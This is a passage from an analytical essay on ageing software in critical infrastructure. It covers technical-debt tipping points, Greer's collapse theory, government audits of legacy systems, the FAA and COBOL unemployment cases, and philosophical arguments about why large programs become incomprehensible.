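Raising the number of required changes from 60 to 80 lowers the tipping point from 280 to 40. A team with a debt of 200 was reducing it at 60 changes, but at 80 its debt grows even though the team works the same way. A temporary increase can also push a team past the tipping point. At 60 changes, a debt of 270 falls slowly, but a single year with 70 changes raises it to 281, and it keeps growing after the number returns to 60.

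If repair becomes twice as productive, a team at 300 starts to recover. AI tools might have this effect, although *AI-Assisted Programming Decreases the Productivity of Experienced Developers* (2025) warns that the tools may also add debt faster. But better repair tools don't help a team beyond 400, because it has no time to use them. Repenning and colleagues similarly advised overloaded companies to cut the workload before adopting new tools, because people need time to learn them.

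The existence of a tipping point does not depend on these particular figures. *A Preliminary Model for Managing Technical Debt in an Agile Environment* (Colla, 2026) gives a team's speed as V₀/(1 + γD), where V₀ is its speed without debt and γ measures how strongly debt slows it. Speed then falls less and less steeply as debt grows and never reaches zero, but if the required work is fixed, there is still a debt above which the team falls behind. The model lets the team choose how much effort to put into repair each period, a freedom that a team with legally required changes lacks. Colla also cautions that debt often concentrates in a few critical parts, where it can suddenly block work, so a smooth average may hide the danger.

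Debt may also encourage more debt. Levén, Broman and colleagues (2022), in *The Broken Windows Theory Applies to Technical Debt*, asked 29 developers to extend small programs, some of which the researchers had deliberately made messy. In the messy programs, developers more often rewrote functions that already existed and chose uninformative names, even though nothing prevented them from doing better. If, because of this effect, each change added 0.2 to the debt in a clean system but 0.3 in one with a debt of 200, and the amount kept rising at that rate, the tipping point in the illustration would fall from 280 to about 215. The experiment used short tasks, so it is better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size.

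None of these studies measured such quantities for a power grid or a payment network. The second half of premise 3 describes a credible mechanism, but nobody can use it to tell how close a particular operator is to the point where repair can no longer keep up.

### Greer's theory of catabolic collapse

The American writer John Michael Greer applied a similar idea to whole societies in *How Civilizations Fall* (2005), which he published online after failing to find a journal willing to consider it. His theory borrows from catabolism, the process by which a body breaks down its own tissue. A society uses natural resources and existing capital to produce new capital, which Greer defines broadly to include food, buildings, workers, institutions and technical knowledge. Capital wears out whether or not anyone uses it. A society grows when it produces more capital than it needs to replace these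 losses, but growth also increases its upkeep, and it contracts when upkeep exceeds production.

What happens next depends on how fast the society has been using its resources. If it has used them no faster than they renew themselves, Greer expects a "maintenance crisis", which usually limits itself. The society loses some of its capital, no longer has to maintain it, and settles at a smaller size, as he thinks imperial China did repeatedly. If it has been depleting its resources, it needs more and more capital to keep up production just as its capital is shrinking. Production can then fall faster than upkeep until most of the capital is gone. Greer's main example is the western Roman Empire, which had funded itself by plundering conquered countries and declined over 310 years once there was nothing left worth conquering. The eastern half lasted almost a thousand years longer. Greer thinks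 this was because it let go of the western provinces, which cost a lot to defend and brought in little revenue.

The theory explains how a decline can reinforce itself, but it is largely untested against the historical record. It treats all resources as one variable and all capital as another, and Greer acknowledged that he had not attempted the measurements needed to assess it seriously. A historian could make almost any decline fit the theory by choosing afterwards which resource to count as depleted.

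It is useful as an analogy for software mainly because it separates these two kinds of crisis. In a maintenance crisis, a society recovers because it no longer has to maintain what it has lost. An operator can likewise reduce its upkeep by closing a service or withdrawing old features. In the illustration, a team with a debt of 300 would recover if it could drop 5 of its 60 required changes, since its debt would then fall to 296 in the first year. But the demands on a system may not fall as it becomes harder to change. A power company with decaying software still has to supply the same towns and obey the same laws, so its upkeep does not shrink with its capacity.

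In Greer's theory, decline runs away only if a resource is depleted. Software has no direct equivalent of exhausted soil, because people can copy a program endlessly without wearing it out. The nearest equivalent is the supply of people who understand the old systems, if they retire faster than newcomers learn what they knew. Where training keeps pace, the theory predicts a self-limiting crisis. The analogy therefore adds no independent support for permanent collapse and makes the argument depend on premise 4.

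### Writing off the debt

Greer's model also leaves out rescue by an outsider, and this is the main objection to premise 3. The illustration assumes that a team has only its own 100 units of effort. If somebody paid for just over 20 units of extra repair, a team with a debt of 300 would drop back below the tipping point and recover by itself. A team with a debt of 400 would need just over 120 units, which may still cost little compared with losing a payment system. The program could also be replaced, because technical debt, unlike a car loan, disappears when the owner discards what it is attached to. A replacement that started with no debt would avoid the problem altogether as long as demand stayed at 60.

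*Strategic Technical Debt* (Azarang and Azarang Esfandiari, 2026) argues that technical debt costs a start-up less when its idea is unlikely to succeed, because it will probably abandon the code and never have to clean it up. In the paper's illustrative figures, when the founders give the idea a 30 per cent chance, a promise to repay costs less than a quarter of its face value. The theory has not yet been tested on real projects, and it excludes debts that do harm whether or not the project survives, such as an unpatched security hole. The discount depends on being free to abandon the project. The operator of a water system gets almost none of it, because somebody has to supply the water and the old program's debt keeps costing money until a replacement works.

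Building the replacement also takes effort from the people who keep the old system running, because they know what it does. Suppose the team with a debt of 270 gives 10 units a year to a replacement project. Its debt rises to 279 after one year and 289 after two. If the owner then cancels the project, as owners of large systems sometimes do, the team is left with an old system that has passed its tipping point. Debt can keep growing even when a replacement succeeds. Levén and colleagues cite a study of a company that split one large program into many small ones, and its debt kept growing, though more slowly.

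Outside money has limits. Landry and Sterman thought that American infrastructure could not escape the trap without extra funds, but noted that the Washington Metro did not have enough maintenance workers to overhaul everything at once, whatever its budget. Money can also go to new projects that need upkeep themselves, and owners can undo a rescue by cutting staff as soon as things improve. Du Pont's company-wide cost cutting weakened its maintenance programme in this way, even though the programme was saving money.

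These obstacles make leaving the old system slow and expensive, but an owner with enough money and patience can usually overcome them one at a time. Leaving becomes impossible when the service cannot stop or shrink, nobody understands the old system well enough to repair or replace it, and no outsider can supply people who could learn to do so. If the owner lacks only money, a larger budget could still buy the repairs, even if it came late.

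## Old software in critical infrastructure today

Several governments have counted their old systems and recorded what happened when agencies tried to replace them. In 2025 the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, tried to identify the worst old federal systems.

### Eleven federal systems

GAO's *Information Technology* (2025) assesses 69 legacy systems that 24 large agencies named when asked for the three they each most needed to modernise. It scores each system on 16 attributes, including age, programming languages, supplier support, security risks and running costs. Ten agencies own the 11 systems with the highest scores.

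| Agency | Age in years | Outdated language | Suppliers still support it | Modernisation plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agriculture | 41 | Yes | Yes | Incomplete, aims for 2031 |
| Commerce | 30 | No | Partly unknown | Incomplete |
| Defense | 60 | Yes | Yes | None |
| Energy | 25 | Yes | Yes | None |
| Health and Human Services | 55 | Yes | Yes | Incomplete |
| Homeland Security | 30 | No | No | Complete, aims for September 2026 |
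| Interior | 23 | Yes | No | Complete, aims for August 2027 |
| Transportation | 31 | Yes | No | Incomplete, aims for 2030 |
| Treasury (first system) | 59 | Yes | Yes | Incomplete |
| Treasury (second system) | 51 | Yes | Yes | Incomplete |
| Environmental Protection Agency | 51 | No | No | Complete, aims for December 2028 |

Programmers wrote eight of these systems at least partly in outdated languages. In four, suppliers have stopped supporting some of the hardware or software, and agencies know of security vulnerabilities in seven. The Environmental Protection Agency cannot fix the vulnerabilities in its system without modernising it. Both Treasury systems use COBOL and assembly language, and the number of people who can maintain either is shrinking.

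Age is a poor guide to whether a system is still supported. The three oldest systems all have supported hardware and software, while the youngest, at Interior, does not. This fits Hinsen's point about banks and their COBOL programs.

In GAO's podcast *Which Critical Government IT Systems Are Most In Need of Modernization?* (2025), Kevin Walsh, the director responsible for the review, said the auditors withheld the systems' names to avoid creating a list of targets. But he did say that the 11 include systems that control dams and power plants in the western states. The danger depends largely on whether staff could operate the gates and turbines without these systems. Walsh also described two problems common in such old systems: the people who knew how to maintain them have retired, and some manufacturers have gone out of business, so nobody can buy spare parts.

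GAO's method finds bad systems but can't be used to estimate how common they are, because agencies nominated their worst systems and the auditors picked the worst of those. The follow-up to an earlier list is more informative. Of the ten critical systems GAO named in June 2019, agencies had modernised three by February 2025. They expected to finish four more within a few years and two in five years or more, and had no completion date for the last. At the rate of the first three, the other seven would take about thirteen years. Four of the ten were also on the 2025 list.

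Some of the delay comes from poor preparation. Defense was already modernising its 60-year-old system without a documented plan. Agencies were modernising six other systems with incomplete plans. Several of these plans did not cover what would happen to the old system, which an agency must maintain alongside the new one until it switches the old one off.

### What the spending figures can show

The federal government spends more than $100 billion a year on information technology, and agencies typically report that about 80 per cent of it goes on operating and maintaining existing systems. That share includes the cost of running healthy systems, so a high figure is not necessarily a sign of decay. An agency that had replaced all its systems last year and was building nothing new would report 100 per cent.

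The share of the budget spent on upkeep also rises when new work is cut. If an agency spends $80 million on upkeep and $20 million on new projects, then cuts the new projects to $10 million, upkeep goes from 80 to 89 per cent of the budget although no system has changed. Software subscriptions can have a similar effect because they are a running cost.

The British Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *State of digital government review* (2025) reported that some large public bodies spent 70 to 85 per cent of their technology budgets on upkeep, compared with 67 to 70 per cent in heavily regulated private industries and closer to 60 per cent among organisations that lead in digital technology. If the American agencies count in roughly the same way, their 80 per cent is high but not extraordinary. The cost of providing the same service year after year would be better evidence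 of decay. The review came closer to this when it reported that legacy systems often cost three or four times as much to maintain as modern alternatives, citing the British tax authority's COBOL contracts, but that compares costs at one moment and does not show them rising.

Almost a decade before its 2025 review, GAO recommended that the White House budget office direct agencies to identify the systems they needed to modernise. The office had still not done so in 2025, and GAO asked Congress to act. In April 2026 three members of the House introduced the *Legacy IT Reduction Act of 2026*, which would give agencies a year to list their legacy systems and two years to produce a modernisation plan. The bill authorises no new funding and appeared to have no companion in the Senate, according to MeriTalk's *House Bill Takes Aim at Cutting Federal Agency Legacy IT Tech* (2026). An inventory would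 at least let auditors measure how much of the agencies' IT is old. But if premise 3 is right that owners underfund maintenance, a law that requires plans without funding them addresses the smaller part of the problem.

### Air traffic control

In 2023 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) shut down the national airspace after an outage in an ageing system, then assessed all 138 of its air traffic control systems. According to GAO's *Air Traffic Control* (2024), the agency rated 51 of them unsustainable and 54 potentially unsustainable, for reasons including outdated functions and a lack of spare parts. Of these 105 systems, 58 were critical to the safety and efficiency of air traffic.

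GAO singled out 17 systems as especially worrying. The FAA expected to finish replacing 13 of them between 2030 and 2035 and had no project to replace the other four. The oldest was 50 years old, but three were less than ten years old, including one that was only two, so evidently an operator may be unable to sustain even a new system.

In July 2025 Congress gave the FAA $12.5 billion for a much faster programme, whose first phase is due to end in December 2028. GAO's *Air Traffic Control Systems* (2026) found progress, with the FAA reporting by May 2026 that it had replaced 2,560 of 5,170 old copper lines with fibre-optic cable. Other parts have hardly begun. Aviation Week's *FAA Radar System Upgrade Schedule Slips Two Months* reported in September 2026 that 1.6 per cent of radar replacement installations were complete.

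The difficulty has shifted towards coordination. GAO found 11,389 project schedules and no master schedule, so different projects had booked installations at the same sites, generally without coordinating the work to limit disruption to controllers. The FAA also had no reliable estimate of the programme's lifetime cost. Its estimate covered only the first phase and left out most of that phase's operating costs. A larger budget can get an organisation out of the capability trap, as it did at BP's refinery, but here it has also led to many simultaneous changes to a service that has to run every day.

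On 13 November 2026, a telecommunications failure stopped departures across the United States, and airlines cancelled thousands of flights. The FAA said its old equipment had become unstable when the network received about 1,000 connection attempts every four to five seconds (EconoTimes, *U.S. Air-Traffic Outage Exposes Risks in FAA Modernization*, 2026). In the months before the failure, the agency had been warned that it was upgrading its systems too fast and with too little coordination (Terpstra, *In its rush to upgrade air traffic control*, 2026). It is therefore unclear how much of the blame belongs to the old equipment and how much to the rush to replace it.

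Other outages have mixed causes too. The one in 2023 began when somebody accidentally deleted critical files, TechSpot reported. *Outdated FAA systems blamed for flight disruptions* (Williams, 2026) reports that an equipment failure and a severed fibre-optic cable together disrupted thousands of flights in the Northeast in September 2026. Deleted files and cut cables can disrupt new systems as well. Age probably matters more for the consequences, because an old system may have less protection against a mistake and take longer to recover from it.

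GAO concluded that ageing and unreliable technology had contributed to an increase in flight delays and aviation incidents. Of all the audits here, this is the clearest official statement that failures are rising. More traffic also causes more delays, so ageing technology cannot account for the whole increase.

### Counting in Britain and South Australia

Some British systems are as old as the American ones. The National Audit Office's *Digital transformation in government* (2023) dated the Police National Computer, the main database of criminal records, to 1974. Police made about 150 million searches and updates on it a year. The computer system for the state pension, which paid out around £104 billion a year, dated from 1988.

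The 2025 government review estimated that legacy technology made up 28 per cent of central government's systems in 2024, up from 26 per cent the year before. The share ranged from 10 to 60 per cent across departments. These figures come from a survey in which about 15 per cent of respondents could not guess the size of their legacy estate, so the two-point rise could easily be survey error.

Counts of the most dangerous systems are also hard to interpret. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Scores of Critical UK Government IT Systems Have Major Security Holes*, departments reported 228 legacy systems in March 2024, 28 per cent of them "red-rated", meaning that trouble was both likely and serious. Two years later, TechRadar's *One in four UK government computer systems are running on outdated technology* reported 319 systems, with nearly a quarter red-rated. The number of red-rated systems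 therefore rose from about 64 to somewhere below 80, while their share fell. The increase may only mean that departments became better at finding them.

This series cannot be extended, because the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology suspended legacy reporting in 2025. In the department's parliamentary answer, *Government Departments* (2026), a minister said that it had done so because of the burden on departments, and so could not give a full account of which systems they had since fixed or retired. The department later postponed its new data-gathering from June to autumn 2026. The next figures will not be directly comparable with the old ones, because the government adopted new definitions in August.

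The government also told MPs that it could not publish its annual spending on digital transformation because its financial systems do not allow it (UK Parliament, *Government unable to say how much it spends on digital transformation*, 2026). It has promised to produce a plan for a modernisation taskforce by the end of 2026. It has also tried AI tools on old code and says they did nine months of work in four weeks (Beyond the Vote, *Letter from the Department of Science, Innovation and Technology*, 2026).

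The Audit Office of South Australia's *Review of legacy ICT systems* (2026) asked nine agencies for lists of all their applications and classified 195 of the 812, or 24 per cent, as legacy. Agencies considered 148 of the 195 essential to their work, and at three agencies every essential application was legacy. In a wider survey of 18 agencies, most had secured only part of the money for replacements, or none. However, the auditors had no major concerns about backup and recovery in the agencies they tested, so the failure of an old system is less likely to cause permanent data loss there.

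One case study is a child protection system from 2009. The supplier's normal support for it has ended, and the department that uses it relies on a few specialists to keep it running, which becomes a strain whenever one of them is on leave. Staff enter the same data twice and keep supplementary systems for jobs the main one cannot do. This takes time they would otherwise spend with vulnerable children and slows decisions in high-risk cases. None of these problems would appear in a record of outages. The department has started to build a replacement.

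All these auditors examine public bodies, so their findings provide little evidence about the privately owned power companies, banks and railways that run much of the critical infrastructure in the United States and Britain. A private company may find it easier to raise money for a replacement or to drop a service that costs too much to maintain. It also has good commercial reasons not to publish a list of its weakest systems. Outsiders tend to hear about such systems only after a spectacular failure, such as that of Southwest Airlines in 2022, and these failures are an even less representative sample than GAO's 11 systems.

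### COBOL and the unemployment claims of 2020

An audit can show that a system is old, but not how much its age harms the public. The economist Michael Navarrete found a way to estimate this for American unemployment insurance, which each state administers with its own software. All the states once used COBOL. By 2020, 22 had replaced it and 28 still used it. The pandemic then hit every state at once, and each remaining week of the year brought more new claims than any week on record before the pandemic.

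Navarrete (2026), in *COBOLing Together UI Benefits*, compared daily credit and debit card spending in the COBOL states and the other states before and after the national emergency declaration of 13 March 2020. Spending in the two groups had moved together until then. It then fell in both, but through the end of December spending relative to its January level averaged 4.1 percentage points lower in the COBOL states.

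Some of that gap reflects political differences between the states rather than their computers. COBOL states leaned Democratic, and people there were more cautious about the virus and stayed at home more. When Navarrete adjusted for each state's Republican vote in 2016, as a stand-in for such attitudes, the gap shrank to 2.8 points. Adjusting for infection rates, poverty, education and several other differences as well left it between 2.4 and 2.8 points.

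Old software probably reduced spending by delaying payments. The share of claims paid more than 70 days late rose 2.1 percentage points more in states that used COBOL than in other states. Wisconsin's system had grown to about 8.6 million lines of code over fifty years, and in June the state was still processing claims from March. The unit that handled its rejected claims grew from 16 people to 140.

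Navarrete estimated the loss to the economy at no less than $40 billion, counting only April to July 2020 and the kinds of spending that people usually do by card. The estimate in an early version of the study was $181 billion, according to the blog post *COBOL and Our Government* (2021), so the amount depends heavily on the assumptions. Wisconsin later signed a contract to modernise its software for up to $16.5 million. At that price, all 28 states could have modernised theirs for less than $500 million if none of the projects had failed or gone over budget.

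Even 2.8 points may be too high. COBOL systems were old in other ways too, with clumsy websites or no mobile version, and Navarrete acknowledges that the language itself may not account for the whole difference. The effect is also surprisingly large. Navarrete cites an estimate by Ganong and colleagues that the extra $600 a week Congress added to every unemployment payment raised total spending by 2.7 per cent. Old software would have had to reduce spending by about as much as the entire supplement raised it, and a 2.1-point difference in long delays seems too small for that. People giving up on filing claims, and the knock-on effects of lower spending, could explain part of the discrepancy. The rest probably reflects other differences between the states.

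The study's evidence about timing is stronger. Before the pandemic, COBOL states had a smaller share of very late payments than states that had modernised. The old systems did routine work well, and their record in 2019 would have given officials no reason to replace them. The systems struggled when claims surged and Congress changed who could claim and how much they would get.

Congress made the $600 supplement a flat amount because reprogramming the states' old systems would have delayed the money too long. A senior adviser to the Speaker of the House told Navarrete that members would have preferred to raise benefits to a higher proportion of each person's former wages. With the flat amount, the typical recipient got more from unemployment benefits than from working. The systems kept paying people, but for some months the government could not make them do what it wanted, which was a temporary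 loss of control in the sense used here.

### How replacement goes

The US Department of Veterans Affairs keeps its patients' health records in a system that is more than 30 years old. It tried and failed three times to replace the system between 2001 and 2018, according to GAO's *Federal Efforts to Update Old IT are Years Behind Schedule* (2025). A fourth attempt reached an initial rollout, but clinicians and other users reported problems, and the department paused the project in 2023 to rethink it. More than a year later, it still had not decided when the new system would be fully working. The department has had to pay for both the old system and the attempts to replace it.

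The British state savings bank, NS&I, began its own replacement programme in 2020. The Public Accounts Committee concluded in *NS&I's transformation programme* (2026) that the bank lacked the skills for the job. The programme was officially rated red for two years running, which means that success appears unachievable. It has been in a "reset" since 2024, with few results. In the 2025 review, the British government's major technology programmes were 60 per cent more likely than other kinds of project to be rated red, and only 9 per cent of them were rated green.

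A replacement can also work worse than the system it replaced, at least at first. When the US Department of Education launched a new student aid application form in 2023, errors affected about 30 per cent of the forms.

Unemployment insurance offers the best evidence that replacement can succeed, because 22 states had moved off COBOL before the pandemic. Mississippi and Maine did so through a consortium whose members share one system and split its maintenance costs, so a small state does not have to pay for a whole replacement alone. Both had the shared software fully in place by the time the pandemic began, but the other three members did not. States with less generous benefits modernised too. Florida and North Carolina had left COBOL by 2020, while California and New Jersey were still using it.

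The states got rid of the old software and went on paying benefits, but long delays continued. In each of the last six months of 2020, more than 15 per cent of claims were over 70 days late in the modernised states too. A new system may be easier to change, but it still needs staff to deal with the claims it rejects. For states that have yet to modernise, Navarrete repeats earlier researchers' advice to allow enough time and test the software extensively with the people who will use it.

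### Rising failure or expensive persistence?

Showing that failures are rising would require measuring the reliability of the same services in the same way over many years. The 2025 British review found no consistent measure of reliability across the public sector. It counted 123 outages affecting NHS England in 2024, which often forced staff back to paper, but one year of data cannot establish a trend. Warnings cannot replace such measurements. In 2011–12, at least £480 billion of revenue depended on old systems, which already worried the National Audit Office, but most of those services have kept running since.

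The public record is also biased towards bad news. GAO looks for the worst systems, and journalists write about cancelled flights. When an agency replaces a system without trouble, hardly anybody outside it notices. South Australian auditors found that agencies had retired a few old applications during the audit and that one agency had upgraded all its operating systems, which few people would have heard about otherwise.

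Some failures also go unreported. If officials drop a policy because the software could not handle it, no outage occurs, and the public may never learn what they originally wanted. The reason for the flat $600 is known because an adviser happened to tell an economist. A record made up mostly of outages and cancelled projects therefore misses many successful replacements and many changes that nobody could make in time.

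On balance, most of these systems still do their usual work without failing more often, but they take a lot of money and staff time to run. They are most likely to fail when demand or the rules change suddenly. Air traffic control is the main exception, since GAO links its ageing equipment to a growing number of delays and incidents.

These cases support the first half of premise 3 well, since owners on three continents have put off work they knew they needed to do. The evidence for the second half, the point of no return, is much weaker. Several agencies have no plan or no money for a replacement, but that doesn't show that they are unable to build one. The veterans' health records are the closest case, with three failed attempts in 17 years, but the department still had the means to start a fourth.

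## What it means that nobody understands a system

An owner who sets out to replace an old system may hear that nobody understands it any more. That can mean at least four things:

- No single person understands the whole system.
- No existing group of people understands it between them.
- No group could come to understand it at a reasonable cost.
- No human being could understand it at all, alone or with others.

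Each claim is stronger than the one above it, and it is easy to mistake one for the next. If a maintenance team of six retires on the same day, no existing group understands the system the next morning, but six new engineers might learn it in a year. Even a system that nobody could learn at a reasonable cost could still be recovered, because a government might pay more than is reasonable to get its payments working again.

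### Divided knowledge

Normally, no single person understands the whole of a large technology. The telephone switch described earlier had about 100 million lines of code. Reading it once, at one line a second for eight hours a day and 240 days a year, would take more than fourteen years. The product still succeeded, because each of its thousands of developers needed to know only a part.

In March 2017, about 20 people from the online marketplace Etsy, IBM, the stock exchange IEX and Ohio State University met in New York to compare recent breakdowns. SNAFUcatchers' *Winter storm STELLA* (2017), the workshop's report, opens with a rule named after the Ohio State researcher David Woods: as a system becomes more complex, the accuracy of any one person's understanding of it falls rapidly. In all three breakdowns, the engineers discovered connections they had not known about, but they fixed the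 systems by correcting their understanding as they worked and drawing on colleagues who knew other parts. Because the teams had handled all three cases successfully, the cases can't show how often this approach fails.

Divided knowledge is therefore harmless by itself. It becomes dangerous when a piece goes missing, or when nobody knows any longer who holds it.

### Operating, repairing, changing and justifying

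In *Incomprehensible Computer Systems*, a thesis at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, Rosenberg (1980) argued that whether a system is incomprehensible depends on what somebody wants to do with it. An airline's reservation system may be clear to the clerks who use it every day but baffling to the analysts who have to modify it.

People may need to understand a system for at least four different purposes. To operate it, they must know how to use it and when to override it. To repair it, they must be able to restore what it did before. To modify it, they must be able to make it do something new without breaking the rest. To justify relying on it, they need good reasons to believe its results.

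People can know how to operate a system without knowing how to repair or modify it. The staff in Grand Rapids could operate their Amiga but relied on its programmer to repair it. American states could run their old unemployment systems well in 2019 but could not modify them fast enough in 2020. Repair sometimes takes little understanding. One company at the 2017 workshop restored a failing service by moving its message queue to a new host, and never got an explanation from the supplier.

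Control, in the sense used here, depends mostly on understanding a system well enough to modify it. The people responsible for a system can lack much of that understanding even when daily operation goes smoothly. The gap between what the system does and what they understand is sometimes called cognitive debt. Being able to justify a system's output matters for a different reason. Rosenberg pointed out that people who cannot check a computer's output must either do its work themselves or accept the output uncritically.

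### Humphreys on epistemic opacity

The most careful defence of the claim that no human could understand a system comes from the philosophy of science. In *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, Humphreys (2009) called a process epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if the person does not then know all of its epistemically relevant elements. It is essentially epistemically opaque if the person's nature makes it impossible to know them all. Which elements are relevant can vary from person to person, as when one mathematician needs to see a step to accept a proof that another would find too trivial to mention.

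Ordinary opacity is common, since missing a single relevant element is enough, and it can end when the person learns more. A later paper, *Degrees of Epistemic Opacity*, treats it as a matter of degree. Essential opacity is much more serious, and Humphreys thought that most processes in computational science had it. His main example was the computer simulation. In the narrow sense given by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computer Simulations in Science* (2013), this is a program that computes the approximate behaviour of a mathematical model step by step.

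Humphreys argued that these steps are too many and too fast for any person or group to follow in practice. If a computer performs a billion steps a second for an hour, a person checking one step a second without sleeping would need about 114,000 years to check them all, and 10,000 people sharing the work would need more than 11 years. Humphreys accepted that scientists had long divided up work that no one of them fully understood, but he thought this obstacle was different because adding colleagues does not remove it. He also dismissed the reply that people could check the steps in principle, since scientists have to work with what is possible in practice.

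But the same arithmetic applies to a program that only adds one to a number for an hour, and anybody can understand that program. Nobody follows every addition in a payroll run either, yet an accountant can explain the rules and check any payslip. Humphreys could answer that those additions are not epistemically relevant. In that case, however many steps a process has, understanding it depends on whether people can find a description that is short enough to grasp and accurate enough to use.

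### Newman's reply and the cost of bad structure

Software engineers try to make large programs understandable by dividing them into parts with clear boundaries. *Epistemic Opacity, Confirmation Holism and Technical Debt* (Newman, 2015) rejects the idea that human limits make large software opaque. Newman agrees that nobody can check every route through a large program, but argues that understanding a well-structured program doesn't require this. On this view, simulation software is opaque because its developers failed to use known methods for keeping it manageable. Early shortcuts create technical debt, which makes the software harder for later developers to understand.

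Newman was answering the philosophers Johannes Lenhard and Eric Winsberg, who held that when a climate model fails to match the data, scientists cannot trace the failure to any one part. They blamed the constant interaction of parts with no clean boundaries, kludges (clumsy patches added by programmers who poorly understand them), and hard-to-change features inherited from earlier models. Newman thought better engineering could largely prevent this, and cited research suggesting that not all climate models are so hard to understand.

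Newman's best evidence comes from a commercial product. A companion paper, *Data Quality Implications of Scientific Software Complexity* (2015), describes a study by Li and colleagues of defects in a large system over 17 years and six releases. Defects that spanned several components took more than 20 times as many changes to correct as defects within one component, and were six to eight times as likely to survive into the next release. About 80 per cent of these multi-component defects were in 20 per cent of the components, and those components tended to remain defect-prone.

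The study shows how much trouble a problem causes when it crosses boundaries. It does not compare a well-designed system with a badly designed one, and some problems may cross boundaries however good the design. But Newman's general point seems right for most infrastructure software. People wrote it in languages that others can learn, to do jobs that people once did by hand.

This is less comforting for someone who inherits a badly built system. If Newman is right, poor engineering can leave a bank with software that no existing group understands, and perhaps that no group could master at a reasonable cost. The bank may be unable to change it in time, even though a better design was within human ability.

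### How tuning and patching erode modularity

Lenhard (2018), in *Holism, or the Erosion of Modularity*, was less confident that good practice can prevent the problem. He argued that the separation between a simulation's parts tends to break down because of the method itself. Scientists use simplified formulas for processes too small to represent directly, such as cloud formation, then tune the numbers in those formulas and patch the program where it still goes wrong. Lenhard thought this was inevitable to some extent in complex simulations.

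Suppose the ocean part of a climate model makes the world two degrees too warm. Its developers don't know this, and they tune the cloud part until the whole model matches past temperatures. The clouds now cool the world by two degrees too much. If somebody later corrects the ocean part, the model becomes two degrees too cold, so the correction looks like a mistake. After the tuning, nobody can test or replace either part without considering the other.

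Patching applies directly to infrastructure. Two clusters of modules in the telephone switch merged over eight years, which suggests that commercial software can also lose the divisions between its parts. Tuning applies less well. Power engineers do adjust protective equipment to suit the network around it, and two wrong settings can mask each other's effects. A payment system has much less room for this, because the rules fix what each account should contain, and two compensating errors would normally leave two customers with the wrong balance.

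### Why tests miss software errors

Testing is a limited substitute for understanding a program. Symons and Alvarado (2016) argued in *Can we trust Big Data?* that the usual checks work badly on software because there are so many routes through it. Every instruction of the form "if this, do that, otherwise do something else" can double the number of routes. They assumed one such decision for every ten lines, so a program of 1,000 lines would have 100 decisions and up to 2¹⁰⁰ routes, or about 10³⁰. At a billion tests a second, trying them all would take almost 3,000 times the age of the universe.

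When a population is too large to examine in full, scientists usually take a sample. Symons and Alvarado objected that sampling requires errors to be randomly distributed, which is a reasonable assumption about many natural systems but not about programs, where a flaw may affect one rare combination of conditions and nothing near it. They also did not think that dividing a program into modules solves the problem. Ten separate modules with ten decisions each have only 10,240 routes in total, but new, untested routes appear once the modules interact.

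The count of routes is correct, but people can sometimes know what a program will do without running every route. If each of the 100 decisions either adds one to a total that starts at zero or leaves it unchanged, there are still 2¹⁰⁰ routes, but a reader can see immediately that the total must end up between 0 and 100. Programmers can prove much less obvious facts about programs in a similar way.

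The objection to sampling is also too strong, because testers can choose cases at random. If 3,000 randomly chosen transactions all succeed, a bank can be about 95 per cent confident that fewer than one in 1,000 transactions of that kind will fail. But it would need about three billion successes to be equally confident that fewer than one in a billion will fail. These results also hold only while the mix of transactions stays the same, and the mix of unemployment claims changed in 2020.

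Symons and Alvarado's main example was Google Flu Trends, a program that tried to track influenza from internet searches. In one period, it overestimated the number of cases 100 times out of 108. Researchers variously blamed outbreaks outside the usual season, differences in patients' ages, and Google's changes to its own search engine. They knew the program was wrong because they could compare its estimates with doctors' reports, but they could not agree on why it was wrong.

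Infrastructure is more like this case than like a simulation of the inside of the Sun, which nobody can observe directly. Operators can see every day whether the lights are on and the accounts balance, so they can often justify relying on a system without understanding how it works. But unlike scientists, who can stop a simulation, change one thing and run it again, operators can't switch off a national grid to see what happens. As Symons and Alvarado noted, programmers have to patch critical systems such as flight control software while keeping them running. Because starting again would cost too much, they often work around old code that nobody understands.

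### Weizenbaum's incomprehensible programs

Joseph Weizenbaum, the computer scientist who wrote the early chatbot ELIZA and later supervised Rosenberg's thesis, had worried about such patchworks decades earlier. *On the Impact of the Computer on Society* (Weizenbaum, 1972) contrasted them with Mathlab, an applied mathematics program based on explicit theories. A user who thought Mathlab's answer was wrong had either found a programming error or disagreed with a particular piece of mathematics. But many programs used by governments and armies, he wrote, were "enormous patchworks of programming techniques", with no underlying theory that anybody could explain. He had in mind the systems that selected targets in Vietnam and ran war games at the Pentagon.

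Weizenbaum (1975) wrote that when a programmer keeps enlarging such a program, every change causes some part of it to collapse, because the parts interact more or less by chance. In "Incomprehensible Programs", a chapter of his book *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), he warned about systems that were meant to help people make decisions but had outgrown their users' understanding and become indispensable. He had already concluded in the 1972 essay, which Rosenberg quotes, that nobody was responsible any longer for what such a machine produced, and that nobody had any basis for challenging it.

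Weizenbaum used "theory" to mean an explicit account of the subject a program deals with, such as chemistry or algebra. Peter Naur later used the word for the programmers' own grasp of why a program is as it is. Weizenbaum's complaint is strongest for programs that make judgements, such as choosing targets, because without a theory there may be nothing to check the results against. It is weaker for much of the software in payments or pensions, even though that software may be just as much of a patchwork. The law states what a pensioner should receive, so a clerk with the rules and a calculator can challenge the program's result. The results of a system can therefore still be justified after people have lost the ability to modify it.

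### Dark debt

Somebody could in principle study the programs discussed so far one at a time, but the 2017 workshop was about breakdowns that begin between programs. One participant proposed the name "dark debt" for a hazard that arises from the interaction of parts and that nobody can recognise until something goes wrong. The name comes from dark matter, which astronomers detect only by its effects.

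In one of the three cases, a company's main server became so slow that the simplest typed command took minutes. The engineers found nothing wrong with the server or the network, and when they switched to a backup server, it slowed down too. The cause was a separate program that collected log messages. It had begun to stall, and messages backed up until the server's own logging faltered. As a reasonable precaution, the company had also installed a tool that recorded every command for its auditors, and this tool held up each command while it tried to write to the log. Every command the engineers typed to investigate therefore made the problem worse.

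Another company tried to install software on one test server and accidentally began upgrading several hundred. The web server programs on those machines then failed to start. The site stayed up because automatic updates were already broken on a few machines. If an inspector had found and repaired that fault the week before, the site would have gone down.

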